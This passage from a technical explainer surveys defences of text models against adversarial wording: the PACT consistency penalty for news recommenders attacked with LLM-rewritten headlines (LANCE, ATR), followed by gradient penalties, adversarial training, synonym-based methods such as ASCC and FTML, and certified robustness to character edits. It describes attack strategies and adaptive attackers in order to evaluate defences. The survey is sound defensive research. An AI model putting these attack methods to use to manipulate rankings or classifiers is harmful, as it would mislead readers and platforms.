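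$$d=\left(\frac{f(h,\tilde{x})-f(h,x)}{\tau}\right)^{2}$$

The constant $\tau$ scales the gap to the usual spread of scores. It is the average standard deviation of scores within a candidate list, which Chen and colleagues measured once, before defence training began.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, a headline scores 2.0 and its pool contains four rewrites:

| Score of the rewrite | Gap | Gap divided by 0.5 | Penalty |
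|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |

The average penalty over the pool is 1.5. Computing it exactly would take four extra scores at every visit, and 16 or more for a larger pool. Scoring one randomly drawn rewrite instead gives a penalty of 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/4, so the expected value is also 1.5. This makes it an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors cancel out on average. The gradient of the penalty, which is used to adjust the model's weights, can be estimated without bias in the same way, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients and the probability of drawing each rewrite doesn't depend on the weights. A larger pool therefore requires no extra computation at each visit, although someone has to generate the rewrites beforehand.

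The estimate is unbiased but can still be noisy, because the defence training makes only two passes through the data. A headline that occurs in a single training example gets two draws, however many rewrites it has. For such headlines, the recommender has to learn from the variety of rewrites across the collection, perhaps a tabloid version of one headline and a LANCE version of another.

### Adding the penalty to the click loss

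On its own, the penalty would be useless, because a recommender could bring it to zero by giving every headline the same score. The click loss prevents this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recommender assigns to the headline the user clicked, $x^{+}$, out of the candidates $C$:

$$L_{\text{click}}=-\log\frac{e^{f(h,x^{+})}}{\sum_{x\in C}e^{f(h,x)}}$$

If the clicked headline scores 2.0 and the other four score 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the clicked one gets a probability of 0.48 and the loss is 0.74. This part of the training uses only the original wordings.

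The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{click}}+0.3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D_{+}+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{-}\right)$$

where $D_{+}$ is the average penalty for clicked headlines and $D_{-}$ the average for the rest. Averaging the two groups separately keeps the more numerous unclicked headlines from dominating. If the draw for the clicked headline gives 4 and the draws for the others average 1, the bracket comes to 2.5 and the penalty adds 0.75, about as much as the click loss itself.

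Squaring the gap gives larger gaps extra weight. In the example, the rewrite that gained 1.0 contributes four times as much as one that gained 0.5, compared with twice as much under Source Bias. But training minimises an average over the pool, so it may still leave the single effective wording an attacker needs.

Training could also reduce the penalty without fixing anything. Halving every score would cut the penalty to a quarter and leave all the rankings unchanged, much like halving the weights and threshold of the toy classifier. The click loss counters this too, since it would rise from 0.74 to 1.12 in the example. In any case, Chen and colleagues judged the defence by ranks, which uniform shrinking can't change.

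### The test and its two measures

Chen and colleagues used MIND-small, a smaller release of the Microsoft News collection, with 65,238 articles and 94,057 users. They trained the recommenders on five days of clicks from November 2019, used a sixth day to select the models and tested them on a separate set. The attacker targeted 300 headlines, 100 from each of three levels of popularity, and had one attempt at rewording each. All 300 were changed at once, including in users' histories. The recommenders then ranked 42,416 articles for 50,000 combinations of user and history. Each result is an average over five runs.

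The test rewrites came from three attacks: a plain request to a language model for a more engaging headline with the same meaning, ATR, and LANCE. All three used models from Google's Gemma family, which Chen and colleagues kept out of the defence training. The test rewrites were not screened as the training pool was, so some may have changed the headline's meaning.

RankGain is the average number of places that a target rises because of the attack, over all users and targets:

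$$\text{RankGain}=\text{average of }\left(r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{attacked}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the article's place in a user's ranking, with smaller numbers nearer the top. Boost Success Rate (BSR) is the share of user–target pairs in which the target rises at all. If a headline moves from place 900 to 700 for one user and from 500 to 600 for another, its RankGain is 50 and its BSR is 0.5. Chen and colleagues compare each recommender with its own ranking before the attack, so a defence doesn't score better just because it ranked the targets low to begin with.

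Zhao and colleagues, who introduced LANCE, define BSR differently. They count articles that beat an average rank across all users, so their BSR of 0.69 for LANCE on NAML is not comparable with the figures below.

### Results with an unfamiliar family of models

PACT had the lowest BSR in all nine combinations of attack and recommender. The table shows the results for LANCE, where PACT made the largest difference. The comparison includes Source Bias and an adapted version of SheepDog, a method for training fake-news detectors on restyled articles.

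| BSR under LANCE | Undefended | Adapted SheepDog | Source Bias | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 0.571 | 0.552 | 0.548 | 0.526 |
| NRMS | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.587 | 0.554 |
| LSTUR | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.533 |

These reductions are more substantial when BSR is measured from 0.5, which is a more useful reference point than zero. Any change of wording is likely to shift an article's place among 42,416, and if it rose and fell equally often, BSR would be about 0.5. On NAML, LANCE's excess over that level shrank from 7.1 percentage points to 2.6, and on the other two recommenders PACT removed about half of it. The reductions were 2.3 to 2.5 points for ATR and 1.4 to 1.9 points for the plain prompt.

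The effect on what readers see is harder to judge. Under the LANCE attack, a user's top 50 on NAML contained an average of 0.134 target articles (out of 300) without a defence and 0.095 with PACT. A random ranking would include 0.35. Chen and colleagues do not give the figures from before the attack, so some of the drop could have come from the retrained model ranking those articles lower whatever their wording.

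### Leaving an attack strategy out of the pool

The training pool excluded Gemma but contained LANCE and ATR rewrites from other models, so the test attacks were not entirely new to the recommender. The training and test attacks may be even less separate for LANCE, because GPT-4o wrote the examples that the test version learned from, and Chen and colleagues name no other model as the source of examples for the versions in the pool.

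They therefore repeated the training without any LANCE rewrites and tested the resulting model on LANCE, then did the same for ATR. Each smaller pool had 14 sources.

| RankGain | Source Bias | PACT without the tested strategy | PACT with all 16 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANCE on NAML | 632 | 299 | 205 |
| LANCE on NRMS | 1,758 | 1,354 | 1,271 |
| LANCE on LSTUR | 565 | 128 | 50 |
| ATR on NAML | 488 | 342 | 265 |
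| ATR on NRMS | 1,138 | 986 | 901 |
| ATR on LSTUR | 300 | 9 | −79 |

Leaving the tested strategy out of the pool worsened the ranking by 77 to 94 places and raised BSR by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The defence still did better than Source Bias and the adapted SheepDog in all six cases, which is good evidence that the protection carries over to a held-out attack. However, the attacks were related, because each smaller pool still contained the other strategy that learns from a recommender. Testing LANCE or ATR with both left out of the pool would have been stricter.

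### Attackers who know of the defence

In the tests so far, ATR and LANCE had been trained against undefended recommenders. Chen and colleagues also trained both attacks from scratch against each defended model, with the same budget as before. LANCE collected new feedback from the defended recommender, and ATR optimised its rewrites against that model's internal representations.

Retraining hardly helped the attacker against PACT. LANCE's RankGain rose from 205 to 213 on NAML, but it fell from 1,271 to 1,249 on NRMS and from 50 to 47 on LSTUR. Across both attacks, the attacker ended up slightly worse off in four of the six cases. This is at least partly due to the defence, because the same procedure raised RankGain by 24 to 88 places in all 12 tests of Source Bias and the adapted SheepDog. Without those gains, the losses against PACT would suggest a poorly designed adaptive attack, since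 an attacker can always go on using the old rewrites.

The retrained attackers were still limited to one rewrite per headline and could not check how it ranked. The largest gains that Zhang and colleagues found on shopping sites came from trying many wordings and keeping the best. With a BSR of about 0.5, that strategy looks promising. If each rewrite independently had a 50% chance of raising a headline for a given user, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because rewrites of the same headline are not independent and a publisher wants to rise for many users at once. Nobody has run this search against PACT.

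### The cost in ranking quality

Chen and colleagues compared the recommendation quality of each undefended recommender with that of its PACT version. With PACT, NDCG@5 fell by 1.26% for NRMS (from 0.3256 to 0.3215) and by 0.49% for NAML, and rose by 0.74% for LSTUR.

These figures come from tests in which LANCE had reworded the 300 targets, so they don't strictly measure clean performance, which the abstract describes as virtually intact. The rewording probably makes little difference, because the targets make up only 0.7% of the catalogue. Zhao and colleagues had found that replacing their targets with LANCE's rewrites changed ranking quality by at most 0.12%.

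A small drop in performance makes sense because, as Chen and colleagues point out, writing style can itself indicate what a reader will like. The penalty trains the recommender to disregard style, so it may remove some useful information as well as the vulnerability. The gain on LSTUR might come from the extra training, since the undefended version did not get the two additional passes through the data.

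### Variety at a fixed quantity

Adding sources to a pool normally adds rewrites too, so a better result could come from either. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects by training each recommender with four pools that covered the same headlines and had the same number of rewrites per headline. A pool with fewer sources therefore had more rewrites from each source. They also kept the starting model, the order of the training examples, the weight of the penalty and the number of training steps the same.

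The table gives averages over the three attacks, with one column for each pool.

| Measure | One plain rewriting prompt | 12 prompts | Four fine-tuned attackers | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankGain, NAML | 372.4 | 238.2 | 186.7 | 53.3 |
| RankGain, NRMS | 896.1 | 746.5 | 678.2 | 754.1 |
| RankGain, LSTUR | 124.6 | 18.5 | −54.3 | −197.9 |
| BSR, NAML | 0.5282 | 0.5224 | 0.5195 | 0.5163 |
| BSR, NRMS | 0.5428 | 0.5351 | 0.5316 | 0.5280 |
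| BSR, LSTUR | 0.5172 | 0.5104 | 0.5078 | 0.5053 |

Going from one source of rewrites to 12 lowered RankGain by 106 to 150 places and BSR by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The number of rewrites stayed the same, so this is the experiment's clearest sign that variety itself helps. The 12 sources added a second language model as well as more styles, so the result doesn't show which kind of variety helps.

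Four fine-tuned sources then did better than 12 prompts on all three recommenders, so the number of sources is a poor measure of diversity. One possible explanation is that rewrites selected for their effect on a ranking expose more of the recommender's weaknesses. A simpler one is that the recommenders had trained on text similar to the test attacks, since the four sources and two of the three test attacks are versions of LANCE and ATR.

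In the held-out tests, having the tested strategy in the pool improved the result by 77 to 94 places. A benefit of that size on two attacks out of three would lower the average by 51 to 63 places, and the four sources beat the 12 by 52 to 73. The same calculation for BSR predicts a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the observed gap was 0.3 to 0.35. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pools, but familiarity with the attack strategies could account for most of the advantage. If so, a defender benefits from the four sources mainly by correctly guessing how attackers will work.

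The full pool had the lowest BSR in every case and the lowest RankGain on NAML and LSTUR. On NRMS, its RankGain was 754, compared with 678 for the four fine-tuned sources. Adding the 12 prompts to those four made promotions slightly rarer on NRMS but raised the average gain.

Some of these differences are only a quarter of a percentage point in BSR, and Chen and colleagues report neither significance tests nor the spread between runs for this experiment. The four pools ranked in the same order by BSR on all three recommenders, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all three tests used the same 300 headlines, from one collection of English-language news from 2019. The work is also a preprint that no other group has replicated.

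### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

Chen and colleagues used the same penalty with all four pools, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data. It can't show what the penalty contributes or whether varied rewrites would work without it. Testing that would require a recommender trained on the rewrites with click labels alone, which they did not train. In that setup, a reworded copy of a clicked headline would also be marked as clicked, with no penalty for a gap between the two scores.

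Averaged over the three attacks, NAML's BSR was 0.544 without a defence, 0.528 with the penalty and one source, and 0.516 with the penalty and 16 sources. Slightly more than half of the improvement came before any variety was added, and the same is true of NRMS and LSTUR. But the one-source version added the penalty, the rewrites and two more passes through the training data, and any of these could have contributed.

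Comparison with Source Bias suggests that the exact form of the penalty matters little. Source Bias uses the absolute gap and PACT the scaled square, but the one-source version of PACT takes its rewrites from the same model and prompt. Their average BSRs are almost identical:

| Average BSR over three attacks | Source Bias | PACT with one source | PACT with 16 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.516 |
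| NRMS | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.528 |
| LSTUR | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.505 |

On RankGain, PACT and Source Bias each lead on at least one recommender. Source Bias also penalises gaps caused by rewritten histories, so the two methods differ in more than the shape of the penalty. Still, PACT's advantage over Source Bias appears only when the pool becomes more varied. This supports using a varied pool, at least for a recommender that already has a consistency penalty.

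### When reworded headlines fall

A recommender that ignored wording would have a RankGain of zero. With all 16 sources, LSTUR's RankGain was −197.9, so reworded headlines fell by about 198 places on average. Chen and colleagues treat lower values as better throughout. That is reasonable for a platform that only wants to stop rewording from promoting headlines, but a negative value means the recommender still responds to wording, by ranking reworded headlines lower.

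The averages also hide opposite movements. Chen and colleagues do not list RankGain for the plain prompt, but it can be calculated from their other figures. On NAML with PACT, LANCE's attack raised the average target 204.8 places to 19,880.6, so the target started at 20,085.4. After the plain prompt, it fell 310 places from that starting point to 20,395.4. The same calculation gives the other entries in that column.

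| RankGain | Plain prompt | ATR | LANCE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML, undefended | −98 | 1,215 | 1,444 | 854 |
| NAML with PACT | −310 | 265 | 205 | 53 |
| NRMS, undefended | 196 | 1,789 | 2,275 | 1,420 |
| NRMS with PACT | 91 | 901 | 1,271 | 754 |
| LSTUR, undefended | −384 | 672 | 959 | 416 |
| LSTUR with PACT | −565 | −79 | 50 | −198 |

NAML's average gain of 53 places combines gains of more than 200 under two attacks with a loss of 310 under the third. The plain prompt barely worked as an attack, since the headlines it produced fell in the rankings even on two of the undefended recommenders. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same when they asked language models for rewrites without giving them feedback.

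PACT greatly reduced promotion by ATR and LANCE, so the improvement is not just an effect of averaging. But on NAML and LSTUR it moved the plain rewrites further from zero, which a consistency penalty is supposed to prevent. One possible reason is that the recommender learned to score machine-written phrasing lower in general. Suppose all rewrites share some phrasing, and half of them also contain exciting words that add 1.0 to the score. The best solution is to stop rewarding the exciting words. If it is easier to learn a negative weight for the shared phrasing instead, the average squared gap is smallest when that weight is −0.5. Exciting rewrites then gain only 0.5, but plain ones lose 0.5.

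Chen and colleagues did not test for this, but work on search engines makes it plausible. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that the vectors of machine-written passages differ from those of human-written ones by a consistent shift. Removing the part of each vector that lies along that shift reduced the search engines' preference for machine-written text. The correction also worked on text from other families of language models. A recommender could use a similar shared signal to treat all rewrites alike, which might also help explain why PACT's protection carried over to Gemma.

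Marking down machine-written text would lower both RankGain and BSR without making the recommender any less sensitive to wording. A platform could get the same effect by detecting such text and subtracting a fixed amount from its score. The average size of the rank changes, counting rises and falls alike, would show whether the defence reduced sensitivity or only marked down machine-written text, but Chen and colleagues do not report it. The difference matters because, on LSTUR, an honest publisher who used a language model to tidy up a headline would have lost 384 places on average before the defence and 565 after it.

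## Penalising sensitivity directly: gradients, word vectors and edit distance

PACT needs a supply of rewritten headlines because its penalty compares the scores of real pairs of texts. An older kind of penalty needs no rewrites because it acts on the numbers inside the model. It grows when a small change in those numbers would change the loss a lot. *Learning Robust Representations of Text* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2016) was an early attempt to apply this idea from image recognition to text classifiers.

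### A penalty on the slope of the loss

Their classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN) that slides 384 pattern detectors, called filters, along a sentence. Each filter covers three, four or five words at a time, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. A final layer turns the resulting list of 384 numbers, $h$, into a probability for each label. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

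If an edit changes $h$ by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(h+\delta)-L(h)\approx g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The gradient $g$ records how fast the loss rises with each of the 384 numbers. The product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$, which gives

$$|g\cdot\delta|\le\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$$

To first order, then, the loss can change by at most the size of the input change times the size of the gradient. The person editing the text controls $\delta$, but training can reduce $\|g\|$. Li, Cohn and Baldwin therefore minimise

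$$L+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right\|_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update has to differentiate the gradient itself, which lengthened training on one dataset from about 30 minutes to between 35 and 40.

A small gradient of the loss doesn't always mean a stable score. With two labels, the size of the gradient is $(1-p)\|w_1-w_2\|$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the final layer's weights for the two labels. Training can reduce this by bringing the weights closer together, which makes the score less sensitive, or by making the model more confident. Suppose a text has a score of 2 in favour of the correct label and the difference between the weights has size 1. Then $p$ is 0.88 and the gradient has size 0.12. Doubling the final layer's weights raises the score to 4 and $p$ to 0.98, and shrinks the gradient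 to 0.036. The penalty falls by 70% even though the score is twice as sensitive and no decision has changed. Doubling the weights increases the gradient on texts that the model gets wrong, so this problem matters most for a model that fits its training data well.

### Masked words and unfamiliar reviews

Li, Cohn and Baldwin tested the penalty on two collections of film-review sentences, one of them the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, as well as on product reviews and sentences labelled as subjective or objective. To imitate typos and unfamiliar abbreviations, they gave each test word a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a blank symbol. They compared the penalty with dropout, a standard form of regularisation that switches off random units during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them.

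| Test set | No regularisation | Dropout | Gradient penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80.5 → 76.5 | 80.3 → 76.5 | 80.8 → 77.0 | 80.6 → 77.3 |
| Subjectivity | 93.1 → 89.8 | 93.0 → 89.9 | 93.0 → 90.0 | 93.0 → 90.1 |
| Product reviews | 83.2 → 77.9 | 83.2 → 79.3 | 83.4 → 79.3 | 83.3 → 79.7 |
| Sentiment Treebank | 84.1 → 77.8 | 84.2 → 78.2 | 84.2 → 78.6 | 84.3 → 79.1 |

*Accuracy (%) with no words masked and with 30% masked, for a dropout rate of 0.5 and λ = 0.01.*

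With 30% of words masked, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points over the unregularised model, and by at most 0.5 over dropout. Combining the penalty with dropout worked slightly better. With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty was too strong, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 79.3% without masking and 75.5% with it, both below the unregularised model.

Regularisation helped more when the test reviews came from another domain. With the best penalty setting, a model trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews improved in accuracy from 67.5% to 72.0%. In the other direction, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.5%. Dropout reached 71.6% and 62.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on penalising the gradient.

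The paper cites adversarial attacks as a motivation, but none of these tests includes an attacker. The masking was random, so a gain of about a point is very weak evidence of protection against someone deliberately searching for changes that cause errors.

### Training on the worst small shift

A model can also learn to have small gradients by training on inputs that have moved in the most damaging direction. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, describe the usual method, which shifts the word vectors. Write $x$ for all the word vectors of a text, $d$ for the shift and $\epsilon$ for its greatest permitted size. If $g$ is now the gradient with respect to the word vectors,

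$$\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon}L(x+d)\;\approx\;L(x)+\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon}g\cdot d\;=\;L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|$$

The worst shift of length $\epsilon$ is $d=\epsilon g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors. If $g$ is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, then $d$ is (0.06, 0.08). To first order, this shift raises the loss by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5, which is $\epsilon$ times the length of $g$. Training on the shifted vectors is therefore equivalent, to first order, to adding $\epsilon\|g\|$ to the loss.

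The shifted version is also easier to compute. The software finds the shift, then holds it fixed while updating the model's weights. To first order, this gives the same update as the explicit penalty, without having to differentiate the gradient.

By the same argument, two popular methods, PGD (projected gradient descent) and FreeLB, are forms of regularisation as well as adversarial training. PGD builds up the shift in several small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. FreeLB takes similar steps and trains on the gradients from all of them. Both follow the curve of the loss more closely than a single step does, but if the permitted region is small, they mostly smooth the model around each training text. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that one-step and multi-step shifts are similar in language models, which suggests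 that the first-order approximation is fairly accurate for shifts of this size.

According to *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), early users of the method shifted word vectors to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence. Barham and Feizi point out that the shifted vectors usually no longer correspond to any word. Their variant shifts only the most influential words, each towards a single neighbouring word.

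### A word swap is a jump

An attacker can only replace one word's vector with another's, not shift it slightly, and the two may be too far apart for the first-order estimate to be accurate. Suppose that "good" and "superb" are 4 units apart and that the loss at distance $t$ from "good" towards "superb" is $0.2+0.05t+0.1t^2$. The slope at "good" is 0.05, so the first-order estimate is $0.2+0.05t$. At "superb" this gives 0.4, but the actual loss is 2.0.

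| Distance from "good" | Estimated loss | Actual loss | Actual probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.206 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 4 ("superb") | 0.40 | 2.00 | 14% |

The estimate is almost exact for a tiny shift. For the full swap from "good" to "superb", it implies a 67% probability for the correct label, but the true figure is 14% and the decision flips. Even if a gradient penalty completely flattened the slope at "good", the loss at "superb" would still be 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of only 17% for the correct label.

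A distance of 4 isn't extreme. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) report an average distance of 8.54 between words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Raising $\epsilon$ to 4 would include "superb", but it would also include every other word within that distance, possibly even "bad", because ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together.

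One response is to penalise the curvature as well as the slope. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise an estimate of how much changing the input can affect the output, and report up to 8.8% better robustness than earlier methods. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on the second derivatives, which correspond to the $0.1t^2$ term that causes nearly all the damage in the example. Adding this bound to the first penalty raised provable accuracy by up to 23.4%. These are the best results across several networks and datasets, so typical gains are smaller.

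The other response is to train the model with information about where the real substitutes are. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of doing this on long film reviews from IMDB. They generated new attacks against each trained model using two methods. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and creates new ones from the most damaging, while PWWS replaces words one at a time, starting with those that matter most. The results below are for an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word.

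| Training method | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Worst shift within a fixed radius | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Real substitutes chosen by gradient | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| ASCC (the region between substitutes) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Shifting the vectors within a fixed radius helped only a little, even at the best of the radii Dong and colleagues tried. Using the gradient to choose among listed synonyms helped far more. That method uses the same first-order estimate only to pick a damaging word, and the model then trains on the word itself, at its full distance from the original. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the synonym list.

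### Training on the region between synonyms

ASCC, the method that Dong and colleagues introduced, trains on mixtures of synonyms. If a word and its listed substitutes have vectors $v_1,\dots,v_T$, the method considers every weighted average

$$\hat v=\sum_{j=1}^{T}w_jv_j,\qquad w_j\ge0,\quad\sum_j w_j=1$$

For three words, these averages fill a triangle with the words at its corners. For any number of words, they fill the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the words. For each training text, the software runs a ten-step search for the weights that move the model's prediction furthest from its prediction for the original. It then trains the model to classify the original correctly and to bring the two predictions closer together. This consistency penalty is like PACT's, but it uses the worst mixture the search finds instead of a randomly drawn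 rewrite.

An attacker cannot type a mixture of half "great" and half "fine", so Dong and colleagues added a term that favours mixtures dominated by one word. In a CNN, this raised accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS and from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack.

They also tried training on random combinations of synonyms, a simple form of data augmentation. Under the genetic attack, this did 46 points worse than ASCC on IMDB but only 7.8 points worse on SNLI, a collection of short textual entailment problems. An average IMDB review has about $6^{108}$ possible versions, so random sampling will almost never find the damaging ones. There are far fewer combinations on SNLI, where the gap was smaller.

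ASCC reduced clean accuracy much more for BERT, from 92.2% to 77.5%, but raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

### Pulling synonyms together

Yang, Wang and He change the word vectors themselves. Their method, FTML, adds the following term to the loss for each word $w$ in a training text:

$$\text{average distance from } w \text{ to its synonyms}\;-\;\text{average of }\min(\text{distance to a random word},\,\alpha)\;+\;\alpha$$

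Suppose $\alpha$ is 6, the synonyms lie at distances 2 and 4, and two random words lie at distances 5 and 9. The average for the synonyms is 3. The average for the random words is (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5, because the distance of 9 counts as 6. The term equals 3 − 5.5 + 6 = 3.5, and training can reduce it by moving the synonyms closer or by pushing the nearer random word out to a distance of 6. Pushing the random word at distance 9 further away has no effect.

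The push matters because many words have several meanings. "Substantial" belongs to two groups of synonyms, and pulling words together without the push would merge the two groups. When Yang, Wang and He set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the push, they got the lowest clean accuracy. With the push, "substantial" ended up at an average distance of 0.0004 from one of its groups, 3.85 from the other and 6.69 from an unrelated group.

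At a distance of 0.0004, swapping synonyms is no longer a jump. The results on IMDB reflect this:

| Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary → FTML | Accuracy under PWWS, ordinary → FTML |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.7% → 88.1% | 0.6% → 81.1% |
| LSTM | 89.1% → 87.2% | 0.2% → 79.0% |
| BERT | 92.4% → 91.3% | 16.6% → 81.2% |

BERT kept at least 80% accuracy under each of three other attacks. On Yahoo! Answers, which involves sorting questions into ten topics, its accuracy under PWWS rose from 20.7% to 70.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 74.8%. FTML added less than 10% to BERT's training time, whereas ASCC made training take seven to nine times as long.

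A further test shows that the protection comes from the word vectors. Yang, Wang and He copied the vectors from a CNN trained with FTML into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest of the network normally. The LSTM kept 80.2% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 1.9% with frozen GloVe vectors. Dong and colleagues got a similar result with vectors from ASCC.

### Words missing from the list

These high scores depend on the attacks and defences sharing a list of synonyms. Yang, Wang and He counted up to eight nearby words as synonyms for each word, using word vectors adjusted to separate opposites, and the attacks could use only those synonyms. Dong and colleagues also used an existing list for both attack and defence, and left building a better one to later work. The attacks were adaptive in that they searched against the defended models, but they could not use words outside the list. TextFooler,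 by comparison, considers up to 50 candidates for each word.

One of Yang, Wang and He's experiments suggests that FTML protects less well when it covers fewer words. BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so they don't have their own vectors for FTML to move. The researchers therefore added whole words to BERT's vocabulary until it contained the 50,000 most frequent in the dataset. With only 30,000 covered, accuracy under PWWS fell from 81.2% to 64.7%, although the added words made little difference to an ordinary BERT's accuracy on clean text. The missing words were the less frequent ones, and attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones.

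*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* argues that no defender can list every possible substitution, so it returns to shifting word vectors in any direction. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, object more broadly that pulling synonyms together does nothing against misspellings or rewritten sentences. They also consider general gradient penalties less effective for text than for images. A defender can therefore use a general penalty that fits word swaps poorly or a specific one that covers only the listed swaps.

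### A guarantee for character edits

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) do not use synonyms and instead limit the effect of each single-character edit. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Changing "good" to "food" takes one edit, and changing it to "amazing" takes seven.

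Their method, LipsLev, relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual definition doesn't apply directly to text, because it measures distances between lists of numbers. Inserting a character also changes the length of the input. LipsLev therefore uses the Levenshtein distance. Let $m(S)$ be the margin of text $S$, here the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. If

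$$|m(S)-m(S')|\le G\cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')$$

for every other text $S'$, then $k$ edits leave a margin of at least $m(S)-kG$. The number of edits that the classifier is certain to withstand is $m(S)/G$, rounded down. With a margin of 7 and a $G$ of 3, two edits leave at least 1. Three edits could bring the margin down to −2, so the certificate covers only two.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues find $G$ by multiplying limits for each stage of a small character-level CNN. The first limit is the most that one edit can change the character vectors, which depends on the longest vector and the largest distance between any two. The other two limits are the most that the convolution and the final layer can each multiply that change. If the three limits are 0.5, 4 and 1.5, $G$ is 3. The calculation holds for any edit, so it covers an attacker who knows everything about the model. It is pessimistic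 because it assumes that one edit can have the worst possible effect at every stage.

Ordinary training leaves $G$ far too large. On short film reviews, the best of three ways of measuring the vectors gave a $G$ of 129, so a text would need a margin of 129 to be certain of withstanding one edit, and no text had one. Adding $G$ to the loss as a penalty didn't solve the problem. A moderate penalty reduced $G$ to 8.8 and kept clean accuracy at 81.6%, but only 0.1% of texts got a certificate for one edit. A stronger penalty reduced clean accuracy to 57.5%, barely above the 55.7% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. A likely reason is that the penalty shrinks the margins along with $G$, just as halving the toy classifier's weights and threshold did.

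LipsLev instead divides each layer's output by that layer's limit throughout training. This keeps $G$ at 1 or below, so training can improve the certificates only by widening the margins.

### The price of the certificate

On the short film reviews, enforcing the limit reduced clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6%, and 7.2% of texts got a certificate for one edit. Results were better on other datasets. In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly after the given number of edits.

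| Dataset | Clean | One edit, every version tried | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

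*Each row shows the version of LipsLev with the highest certified accuracy for one edit.*

For one edit, a computer can try every possible version of a text, up to 85,686 for a news item, so the certificate can be compared with the exact answer. On news topics, 62.1% of texts withstood every edit, but LipsLev's cautious certificate could prove this for only 38.8%. LipsLev is much faster, however, taking about 0.01 seconds per text instead of 29. Two edits produce too many versions to try, so the exact figure for news topics is known only to lie between the 13.9% that LipsLev could certify and the 46.5% that survived an automated attack called Charmer.

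The fake-news row covers only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, certified accuracy was 88.9% for one edit, 38.5% for four and 4.3% for ten. Within the news-topic and short-review datasets, longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The classifier's design may also contribute, because it adds up evidence from every position, so a long text can build up a wide margin while the limit per edit stays the same. Length doesn't fully explain the results, since the long film reviews did far worse than the fake news.

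A count of edits is also a poor measure of meaning. Changing "not good" to "now good" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, yet a model scores better on the certificate if its prediction stays the same. Replacing "good" with "amazing" keeps the text favourable but takes seven edits, more than the certificate covers for most texts. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly against typos, which a spelling corrector can often undo, though without a guarantee.

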